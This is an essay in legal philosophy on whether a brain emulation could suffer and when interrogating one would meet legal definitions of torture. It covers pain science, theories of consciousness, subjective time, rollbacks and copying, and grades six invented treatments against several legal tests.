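The standard scientific definition of pain does not require an injury. The International Association for the Study of Pain's 2020 definition, its first revision since 1979, describes pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience "associated with, or resembling that associated with, actual or ...". The word "resembling" covers a patient whose back feels as if it had been stabbed when it hasn't. The notes to the definition distinguish pain from nociception, the nervous system's signalling of harmful events, and advise doctors to respect a person's report of pain.

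Many patients feel pain that doctors can't trace to damage in the part that hurts. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* gives fibromyalgia and chronic migraine as examples of painful conditions without demonstrable bodily damage. *Disorders of Consciousness* gives two other examples, pain in amputated limbs and thalamic pain, which occurs without any signal from the body's damage sensors.

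People with phantom-limb pain feel pain in a part of the body that does not exist, so an emulated mind might also feel pain in a simulated hand. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the cut nerves in the stump may still be sending signals to the brain.

Experiments on the insula, a region folded deep inside each side of the brain, avoid the problem of stray signals from damaged nerves. In the preprint *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026) stimulated the insula in 50 people who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Fifteen felt pain, heat or both, at a total of 56 pairs of electrodes. The researchers accepted a report only if the person felt nothing during sham stimulation, felt the same thing when the real stimulation was repeated, and felt it more strongly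 when the current was increased. *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain* reviews other studies in which patients described the pain as burning or stinging, or said it felt like cramping or crushing.

Stimulating most of the brain's surface does not cause pain. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* cites a 2012 analysis by Mazzola and colleagues in which only 60 of 4,160 stimulations in 164 patients were painful. But even a few painful responses, with nothing touching the body, show that brain activity can cause pain without an injury.

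All of these patients had living bodies and had presumably learned what pain is from real injuries. An emulation of an adult would inherit the results of that learning along with the rest of the brain's structure, so this difference matters less than it might seem.

Some specialists reject the IASP's definition of pain. In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, Cohen, Weisman and Quintner object that it ties pain to tissue damage but also allows pain without tissue damage. They would define pain as an unpleasant experience associated with nociception, and they cite a review that found no convincing demonstration of pain without nociception. On their definition, an emulated mind with no working nociception could feel distress but not pain.

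The insula experiments are hard to fit into this view because an electrode in the brain causes pain when nothing is harming the body. Cohen and colleagues could reply that the current activates part of what they call the "nociceptive apparatus", which also includes elements of the immune system. But if activity in the brain's part of that apparatus is enough for pain, a faithful emulation would have a working copy of that part. Cohen and colleagues also distinguish pain from suffering, and the Convention Against Torture covers both. A mind that was not in pain by their definition could therefore still be a victim of torture.

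### Pain without distress

A few people with brain damage feel pain but do not mind it. This condition, pain asymbolia, has been in the medical literature since Paul Schilder described eleven cases between 1928 and 1930, according to *Pain asymbolia*, an article in German. Patients say they are in pain, often intense pain, but it does not distress them and they do not try to avoid its cause. Some report that the pain does not seem to belong to them, according to *Pain suffering and the self*.

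Asymbolia separates the sensation of pain from the suffering that pain usually causes. This is a problem for any definition that makes pain unpleasant by nature, and *Conceptualizing suffering and pain* treats it as the only convincing argument against such a definition. Suppose the makers of an emulation copied the circuits for the sensation accurately but made mistakes in the circuits for distress. The emulation might report a terrible burning in its simulated hand but hardly suffer. A court would have to investigate whether the pain bothered the emulation, for instance by looking at what it would do to make the pain stop.

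Suffering can also occur without pain, as in the relatives of people who have disappeared. The insula experiments suggest that suffering and pain depend on partly different circuits. Parvizi and colleagues produced anxiety in five patients, always by stimulating the front half of the insula, while pain came mostly from the back. Stimulating sites towards the back did not produce anxiety, even in patients who found the pain clearly unpleasant. Captors who could stimulate an emulated brain might therefore be able to cause dread without pain.

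The case of a patient known as Roger suggests that experts could not tell whether an emulated brain was suffering by checking one region. At 28, Roger had a brain infection that destroyed almost all of his insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala, regions that many scientists had linked to the distress of pain. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a test in which he kept his hand in water at 0°C for as long as he could, on four separate days. He lasted 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. In three of the four trials, his pain ratings reached the top of the scale.

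Feinstein and colleagues concluded that nobody needs these three regions to suffer from pain. They also pointed out that the best-known report of asymbolia after insula damage concerned six stroke patients, whose injuries often extended into neighbouring areas, and that no later study had replicated it. Roger is only one patient, and other parts of his brain may have taken over during the decades after his illness. But scientists evidently cannot yet say which circuits an emulation would need to suffer, so the best reason to expect that it would suffer is that it copies the whole brain.

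### The case against feeling in software

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argues that feelings are the mind's experience of how the body is doing. A living body has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits, or it dies. On this view, pain and fear feel bad because they register threats to that balance. William James made a related argument in the nineteenth century. He thought that fear without the pounding heart, shallow breathing and trembling would be only a cold judgement of danger.

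Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, thinks that the brain constantly predicts and controls the state of the body, and that emotions are what this control feels like. The control extends down to the chemistry of individual cells, which must also keep themselves alive. Seth therefore doubts that anyone can neatly separate the mind's program from the living matter that runs it.

Adding a simulated body does not answer the objection that a mind can feel bad only if it has a life to protect. The body's blood sugar would be a number in a computer's memory, and if it fell to zero, nothing would die unless a programmer had arranged it. The emulation would still have no life of its own to protect.

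Other critics deny that computation could produce any experience. The philosopher John Searle observed that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to make them wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to have a mind. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a similar conclusion. It identifies consciousness with the way a system's physical parts affect one another, and an ordinary computer has very little of the right structure, whatever program it runs. If the theory is right, a perfect emulation on such a computer could describe its agony in detail and feel nothing, although the same network built from physical artificial neurons might be conscious.

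*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) reports a more specific possibility raised by Eric Mandelbaum. Neurons constantly convert information between electrical and chemical form, and consciousness might depend on that process. If so, a conscious emulation would have to copy the brain in much finer detail than supporters of emulation assume, perhaps below the level of the neuron.

These serious objections mostly challenge the assumption that the emulated mind is conscious. They do not show that a conscious emulation would be unable to suffer. This is clear for Searle and for integrated information theory, and it is also true of Damasio and Seth, because both consider feeling the foundation of consciousness. If they are right, any conscious emulation must have feelings of some kind.

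The officers in the imagined case would have to take a position in between and argue that the mind understands what they are doing to it but cannot feel bad about it, or feels only slightly bad. None of these theories easily supports that argument.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that any system that matches a conscious brain's organisation in enough detail has the same experiences as that brain. He asks the reader to imagine a person whose neurons are gradually replaced by silicon chips. Each chip does exactly the job of the neuron it replaces, so the person's behaviour never changes.

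If the final, all-silicon brain feels nothing, then consciousness must either have vanished when a single neuron was replaced, which would be unlike any known law of nature, or have faded gradually. If it faded, the person must at some stage have still talked about a throbbing headache while feeling only the mildest twinge. Chalmers calls this person Joe. Joe is rational and attentive, but he is mistaken about almost everything he feels. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe has the headache he describes.

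Joe is the kind of mind the officers need, because he complains of agony but is barely uncomfortable. This argument therefore bears on how severely an emulation might suffer as well as whether it is conscious.

Chalmers considers his "dancing qualia" argument stronger ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). If neurons and chips produced very different experiences, two brains in the series would have to differ noticeably in what they felt, even though no more than a tenth of their parts differed. A surgeon could then install the silicon version of that tenth in a person's head, next to the original, and add a switch between the two. In Chalmers's example, flipping the switch makes an apple change from red to blue. If the person were in pain, flipping it back and forth would move him between agony and mild discomfort. He would notice nothing, even while paying full attention, because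 the processes behind everything he says and judges would carry on as before. Chalmers thinks it far more plausible that the switch would make no difference to the pain.

Searle answered the gradual version with a case, quoted by Chalmers, in which a patient goes blind as more chips are put into his brain. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. An emulation in that condition might suffer while chatting politely, or report suffering it did not feel. Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would have to exist somewhere in the workings of his brain, but those workings have not changed.

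Chalmers presents these thought experiments as a plausibility argument, not a proof, and there are reasonable ways to resist them. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) argues that introspection could miss a real change in experience if the signals reaching the front of the brain stayed exactly the same. This objection is fair, because Chalmers's argument depends on people being good at noticing what they feel. But the objection is easier to accept for a shade of red than for agony, which is hard to overlook.

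Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that conscious computers might be impossible even if Chalmers's principle is true, because the laws of nature might prevent anything except brain cells from having the necessary organisation.

An emulation also differs from a brain made of chips because it is a program that a general-purpose computer runs step by step. Chalmers extends his argument to such cases by imagining tiny people who do the work of the neurons. Fewer and fewer of them take on all the jobs, until one person does everything using written records. He thinks the experiences would remain as long as the pattern of causes did. A supporter of integrated information theory would reply that this process removes the physical structure that the theory considers essential.

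Access, Monitor, Prevent, a proposal for avoiding suffering in digital minds, bases a practical rule on the dancing qualia argument. Developers could create an advanced digital mind only if some gradual series of replacements, each preserving its organisation, could in principle connect it to a normally functioning human being. Nobody would have to carry out the replacements. If the connection exists, the digital mind's experiences should resemble the human's, which gives developers access to them. Developers would then monitor the mind's internal states and prevent any that accompany suffering in humans. Brain emulations are the most promising candidates for passing this test.

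A court could use the same reasoning to identify suffering after the event. If officers put an emulation into a state that accompanies terror in a human brain, the emulation was probably terrified. But the argument shows only that its experiences, if it has any, are not very different from a human's. That is enough to reject the idea that it felt only a twinge when it reported agony, but too imprecise to settle a case near the torture threshold.

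The argument also works best for an emulation with a good simulated body, because Chalmers keeps the brain connected to a body throughout. An emulation with no bodily signals would correspond to a human brain that receives none, and no normally functioning human is in that condition.

### Emotion after spinal-cord injury

People with spinal-cord injuries offer some evidence about minds that receive fewer signals from the body. A complete injury in the neck removes most sensation from the body below it. If James was right, it should also weaken fear and anger. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, who had a spinal injury himself, reported interviews with 25 injured men that seemed to confirm this. The men remembered feeling stronger fear and anger before their injuries, and the difference was greatest in those injured highest on the spine. One said he still shouted at people but his anger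 had lost its heat.

Later research gave James's theory less support. In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher found that people with spinal injuries still reported strong emotions, and concluded that people can have an emotion without feeling their own bodily arousal. Hohmann relied on men's memories of how they used to feel, sometimes many years earlier, which may explain part of the difference.

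Neither study shows what would happen to a mind with no bodily signals. People with spinal injuries can still feel their faces, and the vagus nerve connects the heart and gut to the brain without passing through the spinal cord. Roger had lost most of the brain regions that process signals from inside the body, but his brainstem, which helps to regulate the body, was largely intact.

Damasio's own theory suggests how emotion might continue without a body. He proposed that the brain has an "as-if body loop", which can represent changes in the body without waiting for them to happen. An emulation would have a copy of this loop, so it might feel its heart pounding without even a simulated heart, much as an amputee can feel a missing hand. Someone who agrees with Seth could answer that the loop produces feelings only in a brain with a living body to look after, and no experiment on human patients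 can rule that out.

The evidence for severe suffering is therefore stronger for an emulation with a simulated body than for one without. A mind with no bodily signals might still feel terror, but perhaps less intensely than a human prisoner would, and a court should take that possibility seriously.

### Sandberg's rule and the burden of proof

Since nobody can settle these disputes at present, some people recommend caution. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a "principle of analogy" for treating virtual animals. As BioEdge quotes it, the principle is that researchers should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system", and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Researchers could give the emulated mouse virtual painkillers, or leave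 the pain systems out of the simulation.

Leaving out an emulation's pain systems has a drawback under Access, Monitor, Prevent. The emulation no longer has the same organisation as a normal brain, so the dancing qualia argument cannot show what it feels.

In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that a suffering human emulation is obviously as bad as a suffering human. He did not think philosophers could establish by reasoning alone whether software can suffer. He thought they would start to get useful information only when they could ask a human emulation whether it was conscious and in pain.

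An emulation's report that it was in pain could not show that it was conscious. An accurate emulation of a person would say it was in pain whenever that person would have said so, because it copies the processes that produce speech. Searle and Tononi would expect the same report from an emulation that felt nothing. If the emulation was conscious, its report would help to show how badly it was suffering.

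Sandberg's principle is a good rule for laboratories, where caution causes some inconvenience but carelessness might cause great suffering. It cannot replace evidence in court. The European Court required proof beyond reasonable doubt in *Gäfgen v Germany* (2010), and a criminal court could hardly convict an interrogator of torture just because his victim might have been able to suffer. The principle does give a legislature a reason to ban the treatment without waiting for such proof.

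### Does torture need flesh?

Even if an emulated mind could suffer severely, someone might object that torture is by nature something people do to bodies. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry is most closely associated with this idea. Her 1985 book *The Body in Pain* described torture as combining physical pain and interrogation. In her account, as the pain grows, the victim becomes aware only of his body, his language breaks down, and the people and beliefs he cares about seem to disappear. The torturer, who feels no pain, still has his voice and his world, and the regime treats the victim's agony as proof of its power.

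Most of what Scarry describes happens in the victim's experience, so it does not require a physical body. If a simulated body hurt enough, the pain could crowd out everything else in an emulated mind, just as it does in a human one. A mind without even a simulated body fits Scarry's account less well, because threats and grief often hurt a prisoner by making him think constantly about the people he loves, not by making him forget them. But this is also true of a human prisoner whose captors threaten his children, and the law already accepts that he can be a victim of torture.

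A body matters more as evidence of suffering. Cohen and colleagues quote Scarry's remark that "to have great pain is to have certainty", while hearing about someone else's pain leaves room for doubt. A human victim can sometimes overcome that doubt by showing a wound, but an emulated mind has no wound to show, and many people would also doubt that it could feel anything.

In 2005, the philosopher David Sussman argued instead that torture is a special kind of wrong because it turns the victim's own feelings against him. The prisoner wants to stay silent, but his pain and fear push him to talk, and he cannot treat them as an outside force because they are his. He therefore feels both helpless and complicit in his own betrayal. Pain suits this purpose well because a person's own body produces it, yet it feels like an attack on him.

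Sussman's account requires feelings that the victim cannot disown or turn off. If a prisoner had pain asymbolia, so that his pain did not distress him or seemed to belong to somebody else, his interrogators could not use it to make him plead with himself to confess. A body is only one source of feelings that a prisoner cannot escape. An emulated mind that loved the original person's daughter would be afraid for her, and officers could use that fear against it whether or not it had a body. The account would not apply if the mind could switch its fear off, but captors who controlled the software could prevent that.

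### Is simulated pain physical or mental?

Suppose officers burn an emulated mind's simulated hand until it confesses. A lawyer could call the pain physical, because the mind feels it in a particular place and through a copy of the ordinary pain pathways. Doctors likewise regard phantom-limb pain as pain in the missing hand or foot. Another lawyer could call the pain mental, because there is no flesh to hurt and the officers have affected only a mind.

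The first view seems better because Article 1 of the Convention Against Torture applies the words "physical or mental" to the pain or suffering itself, and the pain of a burning hand feels nothing like grief. But the drafters probably assumed that physical pain involves a biological body, so a court could reasonably choose the second view.

Article 1 of the Convention against Torture covers severe pain or suffering, whether physical or mental, so whether it applies does not depend on how the pain of burning an emulated mind's simulated hand is classified. Under Melzer's definitions, the burning would be called physical torture if the pain counts as physical, and psychological torture if it counts as mental.

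Under some national laws, the case could depend on whether the court classifies an emulated mind's pain as physical or mental. The American torture statute requires prolonged harm only when the suffering is mental. If the emulated mind was in agony for an hour and then recovered completely, an American prosecutor would need the court to classify its pain as physical. The same would be true in a country whose definition of torture leaves out mental suffering. For a mind with no bodily signals, the question would arise only if its captors activated its pain circuits directly, since fear and grief are mental either way.

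## How would duration, lasting harm and vulnerability be judged for an emulated mind?

A court would have to decide how severe an emulated mind's pain was, regardless of how it classified that pain. In 1978, the European Court of Human Rights listed circumstances relevant to severity, including duration and the victim's health. Its judges could assume that a prisoner experiences time at the same speed as his guards and that nobody can return him to an earlier state. Either assumption could be false for an emulated mind, which might run faster or slower than a human brain and might be restored from a saved copy.

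### Fifteen days in 21.6 minutes

A computer might run an emulated mind faster or slower than a brain, so subjective time, the time the mind lives through, would differ from clock time. At 1,000 times human speed, 24 subjective hours would pass in 86.4 seconds, and 15 subjective days, the UN's limit on solitary confinement, would pass in 21.6 minutes. If an officer left the mind alone in an empty simulation for an hour, it would experience almost 42 days alone.

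The anti-torture treaties do not specify whether duration means clock time or subjective time, presumably because their drafters did not foresee a difference. Courts consider duration for several reasons, and most of these support using subjective time. However, the literal meaning of "the duration of the treatment" is clock time, by which 21.6 minutes of isolation sounds trivial.

Longer treatment usually means that the victim endures more and the damage builds up. The lasting damage that the 15-day limit is meant to prevent presumably depends on what happens in the prisoner's brain during those days. A faithful emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human brain would go through the same brain activity in 21.6 minutes.

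Duration also matters because it gives outsiders a chance to step in. If the law requires the police to bring a prisoner before a judge within 24 hours, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed could experience that as a wait of about two years and nine months. A visitor who paused for one second before answering would keep the mind waiting for nearly 17 minutes, so it could be isolated from ordinary people even if its captors let it take calls all day. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that Anders Sandberg raised the question of "time-rate rights", such as a right to live at the same speed as everyone else.

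Clock time is better evidence of an officer's state of mind than of how much the prisoner suffered. An officer who starts a program and regrets it 20 minutes later has not shown the persistence of the police in *Selmouni v France* (1999), who beat their prisoner over several days. But if he knew the speed setting, he could foresee how long those 20 minutes would feel to the prisoner.

### Does a pain matter more because it feels longer?

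Many people would find it obvious that the duration of suffering should be measured in subjective time. *The subject in subjective time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the usual defence that we already measure suffering by how it feels, so we should measure its length the same way. The essay objects that this does not explain what subjective time is.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen builds a longer argument on that objection. He asks whether a pain is worse for someone because it feels longer, if its intensity and clock duration stay the same. The person's beliefs about the time cannot make the difference, because someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. The difference would have to lie in the experience itself, and Mogensen examines two theories of what it could be.

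On one theory, time seems to slow down when a person's thoughts speed up compared with the events around them. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. The theory may well explain this feeling, but Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's other thoughts are moving quickly.

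The other theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer if it contains more of them. Mogensen finds only one explanation of why more frames would make every kind of pain worse. People might be briefly unconscious between frames without noticing, and a faster mind might have shorter gaps. In that case the pain is worse because it fills more of the clock time, which also limits how much difference speed can make. Suppose, for illustration, that each moment of pain lasts 10 milliseconds and is followed by a gap of 30 milliseconds. Even closing all the gaps would make the pain only four times as bad. On these figures, 21.6 minutes of pain in a fast mind would be equivalent to at most 86.4 minutes of human pain, far less than 15 days.

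The best-known argument on the other side uses a thought experiment about a woman whom Mogensen calls Simone. Tiny probes record everything her nervous system does throughout her life. After she dies, people replay the recording on computers, which takes under an hour on some machines and decades on others. If the replays are conscious, each feels the same from the inside, so it seems that none can contain more suffering than another.

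Mogensen replies by imagining a much simpler mind, with almost no memory, that feels a constant pain for one second. He compares this with the same mind feeling the same pain for two seconds. Every moment of the shorter pain has a matching moment in the longer one that feels exactly like it, but the longer pain is surely worse. Two experiences can therefore match moment by moment without being equally bad.

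This is a good reply to the argument about Simone, but the suffering in 15 days of isolation changes over time. A prisoner counts the days, expects to get out, is disappointed and loses track of the date, and by the second week he may feel a kind of despair that he could not have felt in the first hour. A fast emulation, unlike a human being, could go through all of this in 21.6 minutes. Mogensen accepts that changes in thinking can make a pain more or less intense, and denies only that its felt length matters in itself. A court could agree with him about a burning hand and still count subjective days when assessing isolation or dread.

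Judging duration by clock time alone causes problems when a mind runs slowly. The police threatened Magnus Gäfgen for about ten minutes. If officers made the same threat to a mind running at a thousandth of human speed, what it experienced as ten minutes of fear would last almost seven days by the clock. It would be strange to treat this as a week of terror when the mind had time for only ten minutes' worth of thoughts.

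Mogensen may be able to avoid this. A reader of his summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, pointed out that slowing a processor only lengthens the pauses between its steps. The reader thought those pauses mattered no more than a period of unconsciousness. If that is right, the slow mind is not in pain for seven days even by the clock. Mogensen concedes in a note to his paper that someone who believes in gaps between frames might deny that the slower replays of Simone's life contain more experience. Another reader, replying to Mogensen elsewhere on the forum, tried to defend the original intuition without relying on any theory of computation. That reader imagined two identical brains in which the same physical events happen, but twice as fast in one.

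The dispute is unsettled. Mogensen put the chance that animal species differ in their rate of experience in a morally relevant way at 10 to 30%, where the researcher Jason Schukraft had put it at 70%. Subjective time is still the better starting point for a court, because duration matters in law mostly for what the victim lived through. But judges should not treat speed as a multiplier. Proof that an emulated mind spent 15 subjective days alone would be about as informative as proof that a human prisoner spent 15 days alone.

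### Suffering that a rollback erases

Suppose officers save an emulated mind at noon, terrify it for three subjective days until it confesses, and then restore the noon version, a procedure called a rollback. The three days of terror still happened, even though the restored mind feels well, has no injury and does not remember the interrogation.

Doctors make a similar distinction when they anaesthetise patients for surgery. *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia*, an article about sedatives in anaesthesia, explains that the depth of the anaesthetic determines whether a patient has a conscious experience, while forming a memory of it is a separate process. A patient who remembers nothing may therefore have been conscious during the operation.

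*The last low whispers revisited*, an article on sedating dying patients, argues that surgeons have a duty to use anaesthetics because unconsciousness benefits the patient "then and there", by sparing him terrible pain, and not just later when he wakes up. If forgetting were just as good, a surgeon could operate on a paralysed, fully conscious patient and give him a drug to erase the memory. Hardly anyone would agree to that if an anaesthetic were available.

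Erasing the memory of pain does not undo the pain. In 1854 F. A. Ramsey, in *Are the Subjects of Convulsion and of Anesthesia Conscious?*, described the opposite view, that patients under ether feel pain but lose all recollection of it, which leaves them "the same as if the pain had not existed". This is partly right, because living with the memory of an ordeal is a large part of the harm. A victim whose captors roll him back is spared years of nightmares, and a court could reasonably consider that when setting compensation. Some people would say, however, that overwriting three days of someone's life is a further harm, close to killing him.

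Whether a rollback would help the officers in court depends on the legal test:

| Test | What it looks for | After a complete rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1 of the Convention Against Torture | Severe pain or suffering | Can still be met, since the suffering need not last or leave a memory |
| The European Court's torture threshold | Very serious and cruel suffering, in all the circumstances | Can still be met, but there are no long-term effects to point to |
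| The American torture statute, for mental suffering | Prolonged mental harm | Probably not met, unless the harm was already prolonged before the restore |
| The Inter-American torture convention's rule on painless methods | Methods meant to obliterate the personality or diminish capacities | Can still be met, because the rule depends on what the methods were meant to do |
| Melzer's objectively inflicted mental harm | Profound damage to identity, capacities or autonomy | Doubtful, if the restore repaired the damage |

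The European test is the hardest to predict because of a change in how the Court distinguishes torture from inhuman treatment. It now gives long-term effects more weight than it did in 1978, as International Law Blog's *The dismissal of the revision request* points out. This helps human victims, who can use a lasting illness to show how badly they suffered. It could count against an emulated mind if judges also treated the absence of illness as a sign that the suffering was mild, as the Grand Chamber arguably did in *Gäfgen v Germany* (2010).

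That inference is already weak for a human being, and it is worthless for a mind that has been rolled back. A restored mind would be well whatever the officers had done to it, so its good health is no evidence of how they treated it during the three days. Judges would have to rely on other evidence, such as the computer's logs or a copy of the mind saved before the restore.

The restored mind would not know that it had anything to complain about. Its protection would depend on somebody noticing that three days were missing, and on the state's duty to investigate when there are reasonable grounds to suspect torture.

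### A thousand copies

Officers could also make 1,000 copies of the mind and frighten each of them for one hour. Together they would endure 1,000 hours of fear, or about six weeks. But no copy would endure more than an hour, and none would be as exhausted as a prisoner in his sixth week.

Article 1 of the Convention Against Torture covers suffering inflicted on "a person", and Article 3 of the European Convention uses the words "no one" to protect each individual. A court should therefore treat the copies as 1,000 victims and grade each case separately. If an hour of this fear is too mild to be torture for one copy, it does not become torture because the officers did the same thing to 999 others. The European Court reasoned similarly about Palace Barracks in 1978, when it found a practice of ill-treating many prisoners but still asked whether the suffering was intense enough to be torture.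 The number of victims should affect the sentence and the compensation, and it could help prove that the abuse was official policy.

Many people will feel that this misses something, because a thousand terrified minds are much worse than one. It seems perverse that officers could stay below the torture threshold by spreading the fear across many minds. People who study digital minds often add up welfare across them. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, asked how soon after the creation of the first digital mind the "collective welfare capacity" of all such minds (their capacity to be benefited or harmed) would match that of 1,000 humans. The median answer was one year.

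Adding up suffering across victims gives absurd results as a test for torture, because mild discomfort would qualify if enough victims felt it. For example, a state that gave ten million prisoners bad mattresses would be torturing them. It is still sensible to add up suffering when a government is deciding how much to spend on protecting digital minds.

The worry about spreading the fear across copies is more serious. Interrogators could try a different mild threat on each of 1,000 copies and keep the confession of whichever one gave in, without treating any single copy very badly. A legislature could address this by making it a crime to copy a prisoner for questioning, which would be simpler than asking judges to interpret "severe" more broadly.

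It is less clear how to count if the officers interrogate one mind for an hour, roll it back, and do this 1,000 times. It seems better to grade the runs separately, because the restored mind remembers nothing of the earlier runs and bears no other effects from them, so the runs are more like copies that exist one after another. A prosecutor could argue instead that there was one victim, who suffered for 1,000 hours. If guards abused a human prisoner every day and drugged him each night to make him forget, a court would probably treat the abuse as one long course of treatment, and rightly, since the same tired body would go through all of it. Whether the emulated mind's runs should be graded separately depends partly on whether the restored mind is the same person each time, which the law has never had to decide.

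### Dependence on the operator

The 1978 list of circumstances includes the victim's age and health because the same treatment can hurt a frail person more than a strong one. An emulated mind is vulnerable in another way, because it depends almost completely on whoever runs it.

Chomanski starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which one person is vulnerable to another if he lacks something he needs to flourish, can get it only from the other person, and the other person is free to refuse. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. Someone is less vulnerable if he has several independent people to turn to, if the thing he lacks is less important, or if rules limit the other person's freedom to refuse.

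An emulated mind held by a security service would be about as vulnerable as anyone could be on this definition, because it needs a computer to exist and only its captors can provide one. Chomanski quotes Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who wrote that the operators of a simulated world might have "godlike powers" over a mind inside it, including the power to adjust its psychology or go back to a save point. Chomanski compares such a mind to a very small child, but one that would understand its position as an adult does and might never grow out of it. He also imagines a human being with an indestructible device hidden in his body that lets whoever controls it change his moods, intelligence and personality, or kill him at the press of a button.

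This is strong evidence of powerlessness. According to the UN Human Rights Council's 2020 report, a victim is powerless whenever they are under "direct physical or equivalent control" and can no longer resist or escape. The report's examples include incapacitating drugs and the loss of the legal right to make one's own decisions. Control over the software that a mind runs on would surely be equivalent to direct physical control.

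However, dependence does not show how much the mind suffered. A baby depends on its parents for everything and may be happy. If an emulated mind does not know that its captors can edit it, their power to do so cannot frighten it. If it does know, an ordinary threat may become much worse, because an officer who threatens to continue for ten thousand years may be able to do so. A court should count dependence towards severity only where there is evidence that it added to the suffering in this way. Otherwise the treatment of every emulated mind would be judged more severe just because the mind was software.

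As a remedy, Chomanski suggests giving emulated minds a way out, by letting them pay competing agencies for protection or choose which country to belong to. Neither option would be much use to a mind that a security service was already holding in secret.

### Sensitivity turned up or down

The captors could also control how strongly the mind reacts. Suppose they turn up its fear response and then play the sound of a slamming door once a minute for a day. Most people would find this irritating, but the altered mind is terrified every time.

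The law already looks at the actual victim, although a court that used an ordinary person as its standard would find nothing very serious here. A mind with an exaggerated fear response is like the child in Melzer's example, who gives in to a threat that would hardly bother an adult, and a court should judge its treatment by what it felt. The officers could not object that its fear was abnormal, because they had turned it up as part of the treatment.

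If someone else had changed the setting without the officers' knowledge, slamming a door the first time would not be torture, because they could not have foreseen the effect. If the mind then screamed and begged them to stop, they would have little excuse for slamming the door again. The requirement of intention therefore protects people who accidentally upset an unusually sensitive mind, without requiring judges to understate its suffering.

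The same rule has a less comfortable result when sensitivity is low. Suppose the mind had turned its fear almost off before its capture, as a precaution, and feels only mild curiosity when the officers stage a mock execution. This would horrify almost anyone else, but the victim did not suffer severely, so on the ordinary reading of Article 1 it was not torture. The officers might still be guilty of attempted torture if they believed the mind was terrified, since Article 4 requires states to criminalise attempts. If the officers had turned the fear down themselves, they would have prevented the suffering, but tampering with a prisoner's emotions could well be other ill-treatment.

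An ordinary person's reaction is still useful evidence. If judges were satisfied that an emulated mind worked like a human one, and its settings were normal, they could infer its suffering from its treatment, as the Grand Chamber did for a human applicant in *Selmouni*. The inference would be much weaker if somebody had altered the settings. The settings themselves might not show how much the mind suffered, because a fear setting of 200% would not necessarily mean twice as much fear.

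A court would also need to know what the officers had turned down. If they had suppressed the mind's ability to show or report fear, but not the fear itself, the mind could be terrified while saying that it was fine. Experts could examine the software and logs for evidence of which had been suppressed. They could learn more by restoring an unaltered copy and observing how it reacted to the same treatment, but if that treatment was torture, they would be torturing the copy.

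## Which treatments of an emulated mind would be torture?

The European Court of Human Rights would probably call it torture today if officers made an emulated mind feel its simulated hand burning for an hour to get a confession, provided the pain was real. The Court probably would not call it torture if they painlessly edited the mind until it no longer wanted to resist, because the mind would not have suffered. No court has decided either case, and the answers depend heavily on which legal test a court applies.

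### Six cases and four tests

In each of six invented cases, an interrogator from a state security service wants a confession. The mind is conscious, the law counts it as a person, its sensitivity is normal and it cannot escape. The officers do one of the following:

1. They cut off all its senses for 30 subjective days. It sees, hears and feels nothing, not even a simulated body, and nobody communicates with it.
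2. They make its simulated hand feel as if it were on fire for one subjective hour.
3. They tell it that they are about to delete it for good, count down to zero and then stop. They have a backup, but the mind does not know that.
4. They burn its simulated hand for an hour, as in the second case, and then roll it back to a version saved beforehand.
5. They remove its loyalty to its friends and its will to resist, without pain or warning. It then confesses quite happily.
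6. They put it on display for one subjective hour and replay its most private memories to a jeering audience.

In the table, "clear" means the treatment fits the test on an ordinary reading, "arguable" means lawyers could reasonably disagree, and "unlikely" means a court would have to stretch the test to find torture.

| Treatment | European Court in 1978 | European Court today | 2020 UN report | US statute |
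|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No senses for 30 days | Arguable | Arguable | Clear | Arguable |
| 2. Intense pain for an hour | Arguable | Clear | Clear | Clear if the pain is physical, arguable if it is mental |
| 3. Staged deletion | Unlikely | Arguable | Clear | Arguable |
| 4. Intense pain, then a rollback | Arguable | Arguable | Clear | Clear if the pain is physical, unlikely if it is mental |
| 5. Painless editing | Unlikely | Unlikely | Clear | Arguable |
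| 6. Humiliating display for an hour | Unlikely | Unlikely | Arguable | Unlikely |

A treatment marked "unlikely" to be torture can still be unlawful. All six would almost certainly be at least degrading treatment, which Article 3 of the European Convention also prohibits, because the officers hold the mind in custody and attack its dignity for no legitimate reason. The verdicts in the UN column carry less legal weight than the others because the UN report does not bind any court.

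### Thirty days without senses

According to the UN Human Rights Council's report, even short sensory deprivation can cause extreme mental torment. Longer deprivation usually produces apathy, then growing confusion, and eventually delusions, hallucinations and psychosis. The report cites UN principles on detention that forbid depriving a detainee, even temporarily, of the use of his senses or of his awareness of place and the passing of time. Thirty days of sensory deprivation, imposed on a helpless victim to get a confession, would easily satisfy Melzer's test.

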